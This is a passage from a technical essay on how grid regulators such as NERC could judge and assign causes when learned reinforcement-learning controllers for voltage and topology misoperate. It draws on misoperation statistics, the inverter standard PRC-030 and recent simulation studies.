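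In the third failure, a learned remedial action scheme detects that the loss of a line threatens a wider collapse, and it disconnects 400 MW of customers when 250 MW would have been enough. PRC-004 doesn't apply, but NERC's separate standard for these schemes, PRC-012-2, requires the scheme's owner to take part in analyzing each operation, normally within 120 days. The analysis covers whether system conditions properly triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it was effective and whether it had unintended or adverse effects. The extra 150 MW would be considered under the last question.

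That protection depends on how the equipment is classified. NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" system conditions. A conventional scheme lists these conditions in a table, for example "if this line opens while it carries more than 800 MW, disconnect these customers". A policy that weighs hundreds of measurements has no such table, and its owner could argue that it is a control function. If the equipment counted as underfrequency or undervoltage load shedding that trips elements of the bulk system, PRC-004 would apply after all. NERC asks companies to report such a system when it fails to shed load as expected or sheds load inadvertently. Shedding too much in a real emergency does not clearly fit either description.

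### What "as intended" could mean for a policy

PRC-004 never defines intention. Its closest guidance, in a passage on slow trips, is that owners should understand whether the "speed and outcome" of an operation "met their objective". The examples are more helpful. In one, someone has set the timer of a breaker-failure relay to zero. This relay is supposed to wait and trip only if the breaker fails to clear a fault, but without that delay it trips at the same time as the line's own relay. NERC counts the trip as a misoperation even though the relay operated as set. In another, a line relay trips for a fault on the high-voltage side of a connected transformer, which is correct if the engineers planned the overlap to get faster protection.

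In both examples, the intention is the engineers' plan for protecting the element, and the settings are an attempt to carry it out. A reward function is more like the settings than the plan, because engineers choose it to produce the behaviour they want and can choose badly. So a policy could earn a high reward and still not operate as intended.

The NERC documents don't address learned devices, so an owner would have to choose a criterion for misoperation. Four possible criteria lead to different conclusions in a simple case. The permitted voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, substation A is at 1.060 and substation B at 1.040, and each has a reactor available. The policy switches in B's reactor, which lowers the voltage at B to 1.010 but at A only to 1.052. A later simulation shows that A's reactor would have brought both substations within limits.

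**A written operating envelope** is a set of limits that the owner fixes in advance, such as a requirement that every voltage return to its permitted range within 30 seconds. The policy's action fails that requirement because A's voltage is still at 1.052. An outsider can check whether the limits were met from ordinary recordings.

The envelope includes only the conditions its writers thought of. If B's reactor had brought A to 1.049, the action would have passed, although it left almost no margin and a better action was available. Under an envelope, a controller can also fail for missing a target that no action could have met. Some of the 21 test cases that the Jiangsu imitation policy failed may have been of this kind, yet all of them would count against the policy.

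**A conventional controller on the same inputs** gives engineers a decision to compare with the learned controller's. A rule that switches in the local reactor when the voltage stays above 1.05 for ten seconds would have chosen A's reactor, and engineers can easily see why the two disagree. But a company installs a learned controller because it expects better decisions than the rule makes, so some disagreements are improvements. Agreement can also mislead. If A's sensor had wrongly read 1.040, the rule would have left A's reactor off, and a learned controller that did the same would appear correct even if its other measurements contradicted the sensor.

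**The best action in hindsight** comes from simulating each available action from the recorded state and comparing the results. Here it is A's reactor. But hindsight includes events the policy couldn't have foreseen. If a line trips ten seconds later and raises the voltage at B, B's reactor may turn out to have been the better choice, but only by luck. Reviewers can restrict the comparison to what the policy could have known, but then they have to agree on how likely each possible future was. They also need an accurate simulator, and they have to set a tolerance because nearly every action falls slightly short of the best one.

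**The training objective** uses the reward itself. The voltage part of the Jiangsu reward gives substation A a penalty of 1.10 before the action. After the policy switches in B's reactor, the penalty is

1000 × (1.052 − 0.95) × (1.052 − 1.05) ≈ 0.20

The "wrong" action removed more than 80 percent of the penalty. A's reactor would have removed all of it and earned the bonus for a state without violations. The reward ranks the two actions, but it has no threshold below which an action counts as a misoperation.

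A single action is also a poor test of this objective. Reinforcement learning typically searches for a policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

This is the expected sum of the rewards rₜ at each step t, where the factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Because the sum is averaged over many situations, a policy can score well overall and still choose badly in a rare one. The reward may also omit something that matters, as the first reward in the ISO New England research omitted transformer wear. A policy trained by imitation, like the one from Jiangsu, has no reward.

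The written envelope is the most workable test for deciding whether to open an investigation, because it exists before the event and an outside engineer can apply it without the company's simulator or its network. Hindsight can then help establish whether the policy could have avoided the breach. The training objective is more useful later as a possible explanation of a bad action than as a test of whether the action was bad.

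### The inverter precedent

Regulators have already faced large disturbances in which PRC-004 did not cover most of the equipment at fault. In August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in California caused short circuits on transmission lines. Protection cleared them quickly, but about 1,200 MW of solar generation was still lost in the largest disturbance. Many inverters miscalculated the frequency from the distorted waveform and disconnected, although the actual frequency was close to normal. Others stopped supplying current because their manufacturers had programmed them to do so at low voltage. Near Odessa, Texas, faults at conventional power plants led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar output in May 2021 and about 1,700 MW in June 2022.

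NERC has described three inverter behaviours in such events: tripping, stopping the current through the inverter's controls, and interacting badly with the plant-wide controller. Only tripping resembles a relay operating. An inverter can cut its current to zero electronically without a breaker opening, and then the 120-day period under PRC-004 never begins.

NERC's first request to fix this left open whether to amend PRC-004 or write a new standard. In comments that NERC (2023) collected, a Midwest industry forum argued that PRC-004 already covered inverter tripping and that a new standard would be better for evaluating control systems. Later that year, FERC, the federal regulator, issued *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), a rule that ordered NERC to produce standards for inverters, including performance requirements.

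The result for unexpected losses of output was PRC-030-1, or NERC's *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*. It requires plant owners to identify any complete loss of output, and any change in active power ΔP that within four seconds reaches

ΔP ≥ max(20 MW, 10% of the plant's rated output)

Changes in a plant's output due to wind, sunshine or dispatch orders don't count, nor do reductions due solely to a misoperation already being analyzed under PRC-004. For every other event, the owner has 90 days to determine the root cause, document how the plant rode through the disturbance, and determine whether the same cause applies to its other plants. If the plant needs correction, the owner has another 60 days to write a plan or justify not having one. Grid operators can also request an analysis of a smaller change they noticed during a disturbance.

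This trigger does not depend on intention. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-030-1* (2024), the drafting team considered the words "sudden" and "unexpected" but found they created uncertainty, so it used a number of megawatts and a time limit instead. In one of the document's examples, a battery is charging at 50 MW when the plant controller misestimates the grid's frequency and sends a false signal, which makes the battery switch to discharging at 10 MW. The 60 MW change requires an analysis, even though no protection was involved.

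The team also checked that the trigger wouldn't give owners too many false alarms. A 160 MW solar plant in West Texas crossed the threshold five times in 2023, each time because of a known problem with riding through disturbances. A 500 MW solar plant crossed it seven times in June 2024. Four of those crossings were exempt because they were connected with dispatch orders. Two were oscillations, and in the other a fault in the plant controller cut output by 246 MW. The samples are small, but they suggest that a threshold on effects can detect control failures without anyone first deciding what the controller should have done.

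PRC-030 would still not cover many of the errors a learned voltage controller could make. Only a change in active power triggers an analysis, so a plant that supplied reactive power when it should have absorbed it would not trigger one unless its active output also changed. A harmful adjustment spread over several minutes would also not meet the four-second test. In the reactor example, the solar plant's owner might have to explain the lost output, but PRC-030 gives that owner no right to data from the transmission company's controller.

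FERC (2025) approved PRC-030 in February 2025 and made its effective date depend on the approval of a companion standard. The *IBR Compliance Roadmap* by Certrec, a compliance consultancy, gives that date as October 1, 2026. The standard applies to smaller plants outside the formal definition of the bulk system from January 1, 2027. For inverters, it took about ten years to get from the first major disturbance to an enforceable duty to investigate.

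NERC is now taking a similar step for data centres. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers refer to numerous events since 2022 in which computing loads disconnected unexpectedly, with losses that planning studies had not predicted. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that customers also cut their own demand and that significant oscillations occurred, within seconds and leaving operators little or no time to respond.

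On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions" for transmission owners, planners and operators. These include installing fault recorders at computing loads or getting access to existing ones, partly to support root cause analysis, and obtaining the facilities' protection settings. Recipients had to report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. The alert didn't go to the data centres because NERC had not yet registered them as entities under its rules. It was working on a new category for loads of at least 20 MW.

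Under one of the seven actions, planners should treat a change in a computing facility's settings or configuration, or its conversion from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, as a reason to review local protection and stability limits. The obvious counterpart for learned controllers is to treat retraining as a reason for review, because it can change a controller's behaviour at least as much as a new setting can, even though the controller's hardware, ratings and written limits stay the same.

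## What it means to assign a cause

When owners report a misoperation to NERC, they have to name one primary cause. But engineers use the word "cause" in at least four senses, and if they confuse these senses, they may repair the wrong thing.

### Four senses of "cause"

Suppose a distance relay protects line A. During a short circuit, the relay estimates the impedance to the fault, which increases with distance, and trips the line immediately if the impedance is below a set value. The engineer meant to specify 0.5 ohms but wrote 5, and nobody checked the setting. NERC uses this error as an example in its reporting instructions. Months later, lightning causes a short circuit on line B, and the relay on line A measures an impedance of 3 ohms to the fault. Line B's own protection clears the fault, but line A trips too. A parallel line happens to be out for maintenance, so a town loses its supply.

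| Notion | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | The change that starts the sequence | The lightning strike |
| But-for cause | Anything without which the event would not have happened | The strike, the 5-ohm setting and the maintenance outage |
| Contributing factor | A condition that made the event likelier or worse without being enough to produce it | The missing check of the setting |
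| Root cause | A cause whose removal would have prevented the event and which the investigation treats as a place to act | The 5-ohm setting |

The strike is both the trigger and a but-for cause, but it makes a poor root cause because no utility can act on lightning. The missing check is harder to classify because a reviewer might have overlooked the extra digit. A check would have made the blackout less likely, but nobody can say it would have prevented it. If the same company had issued twenty wrong settings in a year, an investigator could reasonably treat the lack of checking as the root cause of them all. Choosing a root cause therefore involves deciding where to act, whereas identifying a but-for cause only requires working out what would have happened without it.

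Public accounts often merge these ideas. In November 2025, someone at a substation in the Dominican Republic disconnected a live 138 kV line by hand, and the resulting short circuit led to a national blackout. DR1's *Manual disconnect and cascade effect cause nationwide blackout on 11 November* (2025) calls the disconnection the "root cause", but under the definitions above it was the triggering event. The places to act would include whatever allowed a person to open a live line and whatever allowed one short circuit to spread across the country.

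Two days later, a cascade in and around Wyoming cut power to about 250,000 customers, some for as long as nine and a half hours, according to WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). WECC is the regional reliability body for the western interconnection, the grid that covers western North America. An account in News From The States distinguishes the trigger from the conditions behind it. The trigger was the de-energising of a power line, after which part of the grid became an island and collapsed within six seconds. One possible condition was that modelling tools had misjudged the local state of the grid. If so, that error may help explain why nobody foresaw the cascade, whereas the loss of the line explains only when it began.

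### The codes for misoperations and for whole events

NERC sorts the causes of misoperations into ten codes. The counts below come from WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), which covers 214 misoperations in the western interconnection.

| Code | What it covers | Count in the West, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | An error in a setting that engineers issued, including one due to an inaccurate grid model | 88 |
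| Relay failures/malfunctions | Broken components, firmware faults and manufacturers' errors | 30 |
| As-left personnel error | The condition in which a crew left the equipment, such as an open test switch | 17 |
| AC system | Bad voltage or current inputs to the relay | 17 |
| Communication failures | Lost or false signals between protection devices | 16 |
| Unknown/unexplainable | No clear cause, or an analysis still in progress | 12 |
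| Other/explainable | A known cause that fits no other code, such as water from a leaking roof | 11 |
| Design errors | Wrong drawings or unsuitable equipment | 10 |
| DC system | Faults in batteries, trip wiring or trip coils | 7 |
| Logic errors | Mistakes in the logic that engineers programmed into a relay | 6 |

If the engineer issued the 5-ohm value, the trip of line A belongs under "incorrect settings". If the engineer issued 0.5 and a technician typed 5, the trip belongs under as-left personnel error, even though the relay has the same setting and trips for the same faults. The code identifies the stage of the company's work where the error arose, which is useful because the company can prevent the next error there.

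NERC's form also has a written description field, where the owner should give the initiating event, any abnormal conditions that may have contributed, the components that failed and the root causes in detail. This field separates most of the four notions, but the published statistics count only the primary cause. They also omit wrong settings that engineers find before any misoperation, because NERC does not ask for reports of those.

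For whole events, NERC's analysts use a broader scheme, the Cause Code Assignment Process. Its main categories are design and engineering, equipment and material, individual human performance, management and organisation, communication, and training. It also has separate codes for events about which too little is known. The engineer's slip would fall under individual human performance, and the missing check probably under management and organisation. A third scheme covers violations of NERC's rules. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Cause Coding User Guide* (2024) requires the root cause and any contributing causes of a violation, on the grounds that companies need both to prevent a recurrence.

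None of the ten misoperation codes was written with training in mind. Suppose a learned relay trips wrongly because its training simulator misrepresented a nearby transformer. If the utility trained the relay, the closest code is "incorrect settings", which includes errors from inaccurate modelling. If a manufacturer trained it, the owner might choose "relay failures/malfunctions", which includes manufacturers' programming errors. If the fault occurred while the network was in a rare temporary arrangement that the training had left out, "other/explainable" would fit, because NERC gives such arrangements as an example. WECC counts the first code as human error, the second as component failure and the third as neither, so the same defect could be classified in any of these three ways, depending partly on who trained the relay.

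### What the counts can and can't show

In 2024, 4.55 percent of protection operations in the western interconnection were misoperations, the lowest rate in five years. Incorrect settings accounted for 88 misoperations, or 41 percent of the total, up from 55 in 2023 even though the overall rate fell. WECC suggests the increase may be because companies are installing new microprocessor relays that their engineers are not used to configuring, and because experienced staff are leaving.

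In 2024, ReliabilityFirst counted 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations (7.22 percent) in its region, which includes parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. Relay failures were the most common cause, with 29 misoperations, followed by incorrect settings with 23. Another 15 had no known cause. Incorrect settings made up about 17 percent of the total, compared with 41 percent in the West.

Owners choose the cause codes for their own misoperations, and some choose badly or never revise their first guess, so the codes are weak evidence that western engineers are worse at settings. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* notes that companies often leave an entry uncorrected after reviewers comment on it, or forget to update it once they have found the root cause. WECC's review of the 2021 data found incorrect settings among the misoperations filed as "other/explainable", according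 to its *2021 Misoperation Report*. In the Midwest, staff spent part of 2025 clarifying classifications with the companies that had submitted them, according to MRO's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality Outreach and Collaboration*. Some of the 30 relay failures in the West may also have been settings errors, since WECC found that many owners had replaced the relay without learning why it failed. WECC advises owners to examine the settings and logic before blaming the hardware.

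The cases with unknown causes are the most relevant to learned controllers. Six of the 12 in the West involved electromechanical relays, which keep no record of events, although WECC believes these relays are now a small part of the fleet. Only two involved microprocessor relays. Most of the 12 were also trips with no fault on the system, when recorders may not have started. So the cause has usually been unknown because data were missing, and WECC's remedy is to install more recorders. For a learned controller, more recordings of the grid would not be enough. WECC notes that without a cause, an owner cannot prevent a repeat at the same terminal or learn anything that would help elsewhere.

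The western misoperation rate fell to 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (41 of 1,208 operations), the lowest WECC had seen. It rose to 4.3 percent in the fourth quarter (53 of 1,223), according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). Incorrect settings were again the most common cause, accounting for 17 of the 53. Six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. These are more dangerous than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the grid for longer. In Texas, the annual rate rose from 4.6 percent to 6.0 percent in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

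NERC's 2026 State of Reliability report covers the whole continent. According to the American Public Power Association's summary (2026), the bulk power system remained reliable in 2025, but the forced outage rate of conventional generators rose to 9.2 percent, from a historical norm of 7 to 8 percent. Data-centre customers twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 MW, and many more cuts exceeded 100 MW. These cuts are not protection misoperations, so the ten codes do not apply to them.

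### A tree instead of a single cause

The expert panel on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 did not name a single root cause. Its final report arranges the causes as a tree. In simplified form, the tree runs from the blackout down to the rapid rise in voltage and the overvoltage trips, and from there to several conditions that interacted:

- Power and voltage oscillated during the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped the swings partly by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines. Both measures raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power.
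- Voltage control was weak. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and active power whatever the voltage, some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected, and operators switched reactors by hand.
- Some plants reduced their output quickly. A plant that keeps a fixed ratio absorbs less reactive power when it generates less, so these reductions pushed the voltage up further.
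- Some generators had protection settings that disconnected them too early.

The third condition did much of its harm because of the second. If the same plants had been regulating voltage, a fall in their output might have raised the voltage much less. Because the conditions interacted, nobody can assign each one a percentage of the blackout. Suppose two conditions together raise the voltage by 10 kV, while either alone has no effect. Removing either one prevents the whole rise, so each is a but-for cause of all 10 kV, and their shares would add up to 200 percent.

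The panel had to find where action could be taken, which can include a practice that every rule allowed. It did not assign liability, because a court has to decide who broke a duty and who pays. A plant that kept to its fixed ratio, as the rules required, could therefore appear in the tree even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

### Two controllers and one breaker

The but-for test is known to fail when two errors occur together and either alone would have caused the outcome. Suppose two learned controllers can each open the same breaker, and at the same instant both wrongly order it to open. The breaker would still have opened if only one of them had made the error, so by the but-for test neither error caused the trip, even though there was no other cause.

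Now suppose the first controller's wrong command arrives at 100 milliseconds and the second controller's at 150, when the breaker is already open. Only the first controller's error opened it. But without that error, the breaker would have opened anyway 50 milliseconds later. An engineer who relied on the but-for test would therefore wrongly clear the first controller. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

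One reply is to describe the event more exactly, as an opening at 100 milliseconds. The first error then passes the test, but so does anything else that shifts the time slightly, such as the temperature of the trip coil. The list of causes then becomes too long to be useful.

If two protection systems on one line misoperate in the same event, NERC counts one misoperation, and the owner codes only the more critical one. The owner should mention the other in the written description, but the statistics omit it, even though both systems need repair. In a cascade like the Spanish one, a plant with a badly chosen overvoltage setting may disconnect moments before the rising voltage would have disconnected it anyway. Correcting that one setting in a simulation might change nothing, while correcting all such settings together might prevent the blackout.

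Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), and Halpern published a simpler version in 2015. In that version, an investigator imagines the event without the suspected factor and may keep some other facts as they actually were. If the outcome then does not occur, the suspected factor counts as a cause.

For the pre-emption case, let C₁ and C₂ equal 1 if the first and second controllers wrongly order a trip. Let F equal 1 if the first command opens the breaker, let S equal 1 if the second does, and let T equal 1 if the breaker opens at all:

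F = C₁

S = C₂ and not F

T = F or S

In the actual event, C₁, C₂, F and T were 1 and S was 0. The investigator sets C₁ to 0 and holds S at 0, because the second command did not open the breaker. F becomes 0, and so does T, so the first error is a cause. The second error is not a cause, because the first command opens the breaker whether or not C₂ is 1.

When the commands arrive together, the model is T = C₁ or C₂, meaning that either controller's error is enough to open the breaker. In Halpern's 2015 version, the two errors together are the cause, and each is part of it, because the breaker stays closed only if both are absent. In the 2005 version, each error is a cause by itself, because the investigator may also suppose that the other did not occur. In practice, both controllers need attention under either version.

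The main objection is that the answer depends on how the investigator builds the model. If an engineer leaves out F and S and writes the pre-emption case as T = C₁ or C₂, the definition treats the two errors alike, although the facts haven't changed. The definition doesn't determine which model is right. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock discuss how to choose variables well but accept that the choice involves judgement.

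Judging the cause of a failure is usually manageable with conventional protection. Wiring diagrams show which devices can open which breaker, and clocks accurate to 2 milliseconds let investigators distinguish a command at 100 milliseconds from one at 150. The same approach can work for a learned controller if the investigator treats it as a single box with inputs and an output. But an investigator who wants to know which part of the controller's neural network was responsible has no wiring diagram showing what each part does, and engineers have not agreed on which variables to include in a causal model.

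### Why "incorrect setting" is a useful finding

An engineer who learns that the relay on line A had an incorrect setting knows what to do next because three things are true of the setting. It can be read, since the relay's file lists 5 ohms next to a name that identifies its purpose. Its effect is local, since it governs one function in one relay. Changing it also has a predictable result. At 0.5 ohms, that function will not trip for the fault at 3 ohms or any other fault beyond its reach, but will still trip for faults within it.

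The word "incorrect" also presupposes a correct value, which here comes from the engineers' calculation for the line.

Even for relays, these premises hold only approximately. Of the 104 western misoperations in 2024 that involved settings, logic or design, WECC traced 11 to coordination, the matching of a relay's settings to those of neighbouring relays. A setting that was right when issued can also become wrong when the grid changes, so WECC recommends regular reviews of some settings. Still, an engineer can usually check the neighbouring relays and recalculate.

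An engineer can't call a particular weight in a neural network wrong in the way that 5 ohms was wrong. A weight is also a stored number that anyone with the file can read, but its position in the file doesn't indicate a purpose comparable to "reach of the fastest element", and there is no calculated value to compare it with. Two training runs that start from different random numbers can produce networks that behave alike but have quite different weights. Even within one network, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the numbers in the file but leaves every output the same.

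Locality mostly fails as well. In a network like the Jiangsu voltage controller, one weight in an early layer can influence the set point of every power plant across a wide range of grid conditions. The weight may have no effect in some conditions, because many networks contain units that switch off for certain inputs, but nobody assigned it to a particular fault or substation.

Predictability fails in a more interesting way. An engineer can calculate exactly how a changed weight would alter the action for one recorded observation, simply by running the network again. The difficulty is what happens for all the others. Take a toy controller for the two substations in the earlier reactor example. Let a and b be the amounts by which the voltages at A and B exceed 1.00 per unit, in hundredths, and suppose the controller calculates

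h = 0.5a + b

The controller switches in B's reactor if h is above 6, and A's otherwise. With A at 1.060 and B at 1.040, h is 7, so it wrongly chooses B. Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers h to 4.6, and the controller correctly chooses A.

On another day, A is at 1.040 and B is at 1.055, above its limit. The original controller gets h = 7.5 and correctly chooses B. The modified controller gets 5.9 and chooses A, so the change corrected the recorded failure but created a new one.

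When a controller has only one weight and one threshold, an engineer can see a better rule, which is to subtract a from b and choose B's reactor if the result is positive. But no one can work out the right rule by inspecting a controller with thousands of weights and more than a thousand inputs, or safely assume that a change that fixes one case won't affect the others.

"Incorrect weight" would be a poor root cause even if an investigator could show that changing one weight would have prevented the event. That would satisfy the but-for test, but engineers could not sensibly act on it. They would have to look instead at the things people chose and can still read: the training examples, the reward terms, the simulator's grid model, and the safety layer's limits.

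## How a learned controller can be at fault

Suppose the voltage at a substation climbs to 1.060 per unit, above its limit of 1.05, and a reactor that a learned controller should have switched in stays off. The controller's training may not have included such conditions, or its reward may not have favored switching the reactor in. The training simulator may have modeled the reactor's effect incorrectly. A faulty sensor may have reported 1.040. Conventional code may have blocked the command, or a second controller may have overridden it. Someone may have installed a different version of the policy the night before, or an operator may have rejected its advice. A recording of the voltage could look the same in all eight cases, but each needs a different repair.

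### Conditions outside the training range

Training adjusts a policy only for situations that occur in the simulator. In any other situation, the neural network still calculates an action, and an ordinary neural network does not signal that the situation is new.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested this with line outages. Malik trained policies in the Grid2Op simulator on a grid of 14 substations and ran them for up to 200 steps. A plain policy kept the grid running for 164 steps on average in ordinary conditions. When Malik disconnected a line at the start, the policy kept it running for only 50, and the peak line loading averaged 121 percent of the limit. A hierarchical controller, in which a policy chooses a general switching action and a safety layer checks it, kept the grid running for all 200 steps with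 a peak of 85 percent.

In the same paper, however, the plain policy also lasted all 200 steps on a much larger grid that it had not been trained on. Its peak loading there was 88 percent, compared with 87 percent for the hierarchical controller. One missing line on a familiar grid therefore hurt the policy's performance more than a wholly unfamiliar grid did. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, which is a reason to treat its numbers with caution.

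This fault would leave a record of accurate inputs followed by a poor action, in a situation with no close match among the training examples. Checking each input against its training range would not be enough to detect it. If the training included separate outages of line 1 and line 2 but never both at once, every input could be within its training range even though the combination was new.

### A reward that leaves something out

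A policy can do what its reward favours and still harm something the reward doesn't measure. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compares six rewards for a substation-switching controller modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. When any line's loading passes 98 percent, the controller simulates up to 250 continuations to look for the action that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network then learns from those choices.

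The simplest reward gave 1 point for each step on which the grid kept running and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. With this reward, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43 percent. With a composite reward that also scored operating costs, overloads, spare line capacity and distance from the standard layout, it peaked at 4,484 steps. Zetto and colleagues think the extra terms gave the search conflicting goals.

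The reward that was best for survival therefore ignored costs, energy losses and the amount of switching. Engineers can have good reasons to leave such things out, so an investigator should not assume carelessness. The controller also learned fastest when its only inputs were line loadings. A controller with only those inputs has no direct information about voltage, whatever its reward contains.

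Zetto and colleagues measured survival but did not measure the damage caused by omissions from the reward. The extra tap-changer movements in the ISO New England experiment are clearer evidence of such damage.

An investigator can check whether the reward omitted a harm by recalculating the reward from the recordings. If it stayed high while the harm was occurring, it probably lacked a term for that harm. If it fell sharply, the policy was performing poorly on its own objective, and the cause is probably elsewhere. An omission should also have caused the same unwanted behaviour on many days of ordinary operation before the event.

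### A simulator that differs from the grid

A policy learns the effects of its actions from a simulator, so errors in the simulator become errors in the policy. For example, *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026) describes how a real grid with less damping than the operator's model may oscillate even though the model predicts no oscillation.

The most useful experiment is in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026). It used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid with a simulated future year of solar output, car charging and heat pumps. The controller could measure and adjust only 10 percent of the connection points. A classifier first predicted from the measurements whether a voltage or line limit was violated. If it predicted a violation, a policy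 set how much generation or demand to curtail.

| Test | Reduction in total size of violations | Violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model and measurements | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Realistic measurement noise | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Training on wrong line parameters | 79.6% | 9.2% |

For the last test, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percent to each line's electrical parameters in the training model, then ran the resulting controller on the original grid. The errors happened to make the lowest voltages look better than they were, so the controller learned to curtail too little. The policy did not run in the cases that the classifier missed.

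The paper describes only one grid with wrong parameters, and another set of random errors might have made the controller curtail too much. The two controllers also had networks of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. Errors of this size are not always harmful, since the ISO New England policies worked despite larger ones. The German controller may have been more sensitive to errors because it had measurements from so little of its grid.

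Simulator errors can also lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) reports tests on a virtual power plant, a group of small energy resources that an operator runs as one. The researchers trained policies in a fast simulator and tested them unchanged in OpenDSS, a more realistic one. The methods' ranking in the fast simulator did not fully predict their ranking in OpenDSS.

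After an event, an investigator can compare what the training simulator predicts with what happened:

r = x(t+1) − f(x(t), a(t))

Here x(t) is the measured state of the grid, a(t) is the action that equipment carried out, and f is the simulator. If the simulator predicts that a reactor will lower the voltage by 0.030 per unit and recordings show a drop of 0.012, r is 0.018. A difference that large suggests that the simulator is inaccurate, provided that measurement errors and other changes on the grid can't explain it.

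### Wrong or late inputs

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, corrupted the observations of a substation-switching policy without changing the simulated grid. Any loss of performance therefore came from the policy's response to bad data. In one test, a new measurement fault could begin at every five-minute step, either setting one measurement to zero or multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average.

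When the probability of a new sensor fault was 20 percent per step, the grid survived about 95 percent as long as it did with clean data. Most faults had no effect on the policy's choice, and only about 6 actions in 1,000 steps changed. But the changed actions had almost nothing in common with the originals, scoring 0.005 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An investigator should therefore not dismiss a sensor fault because the policy tolerated a similar one earlier.

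The researchers also trained a second program to choose the most damaging corruptions and when to apply them. Survival then fell below 30 percent of normal. Some corruptions stayed within 10 percent of the true value, which the researchers treat as hard for conventional data checks to detect. But the program could also replace measurements with zero or a very large number, which such checks might well catch, so the result doesn't show that subtle changes alone would do this much damage.

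Even if a sensor was wrong, an investigator can't assume that a correct reading would have prevented the event. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), the researchers kept one fixed control rule and corrected only its information about loads, and the grid survived substantially longer. Occasionally, though, the rule did better with the corrected estimates than with the true loads, because it took no account of future consequences.

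These experiments changed the values of measurements but not their timing. Training often leaves out delay. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most simulators assume that actions take effect instantly, while real mechanical equipment adds delays. If a controller acts every two seconds on voltages that are four seconds old, it may switch in a second reactor before the effect of the first appears in its data.

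If a controller received a wrong input, the value it observed differs from an independent recording of the same quantity. If no independent recording exists, investigators may be able to find the error by checking the measurements against physics, since the power flowing into a connection point has to equal the power flowing out. A delayed input shows up as a gap between the time of the measurement and the time of the decision.

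Poor performance alone doesn't show which of these faults occurred. *Sim2Signal* (Da, Zhou and Wei, 2026) showed this for traffic signals rather than grids. It introduced mismatches one at a time in the observations, actions, traffic response and reward, and performance fell in all four cases.

### Errors in the code around the policy

Conventional code selects and scales the measurements before they reach the policy. If an engineer adds a line to the grid model and the later measurements move down one place in the list, the policy will receive each of them at the wrong input but still produce an action.

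Code outside the policy may determine whether the policy runs. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a controller with a gate that checks whether the grid has reached its target state. If it has, the controller does nothing, without running the policy. A gate with a wrong threshold could therefore cause the same inaction as a bad policy.

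Engineers also choose the list of actions available to a policy. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, completed 89.0 percent of validation episodes without a blackout using one list, while a policy trained with the same algorithm completed 19.0 percent using another. If the action that would have prevented a blackout was not on the list, further training could not have made the policy choose it.

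The safety layer acts last, and small details in it matter. Malik's paper describes its layer differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the layer typically blocks any action that it predicts will load a line above 100 percent, and substitutes the closest safe action. In the appendix, the limit is 98 percent and the substitute is to do nothing. An action predicted to load a line to 99 percent would be blocked only under the appendix's version. An investigator with the wrong description could blame the policy for inaction that the safety layer caused. Malik's layer also simulates only one step ahead, so it could approve an action that causes an overload two steps later.

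The clearest evidence of a fault in the safety layer is a difference between the action the policy proposed and the one the equipment carried out. But frequent differences don't prove that the safety layer is wrong. After line outages, Malik's safety layer overrode the plain policy 23.6 times per episode and the hierarchical controller only 0.25 times. In that case, the frequent overrides were a sign that the plain policy was performing poorly.

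### Controllers that work against each other

Two controllers that each work properly alone can fail when they operate together. Suppose each controller switches in its own reactor when the voltage at the same substation is above 1.05 per unit and switches it out when the voltage is below 0.95. Each reactor lowers the voltage by 0.06 while it is switched in. If the voltage starts at 1.060, one controller acting alone would bring it to 1.000 and stop. If both act at once, the voltage falls to 0.940. Both then switch their reactors out, the voltage returns to 1.060, and the cycle repeats.

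Learning adds another way for this to happen. In the distributed controller that Fabrizio and colleagues built, each line's policy treats the others as part of its environment, so retraining one policy would also change the conditions the others were trained for.

Grid2Op allows changes at only one substation per step because simultaneous changes may interact unpredictably and destabilise the grid. This limit is sensible for a contest, but it prevents researchers from reproducing the case in which two controllers switch different substations at the same time.

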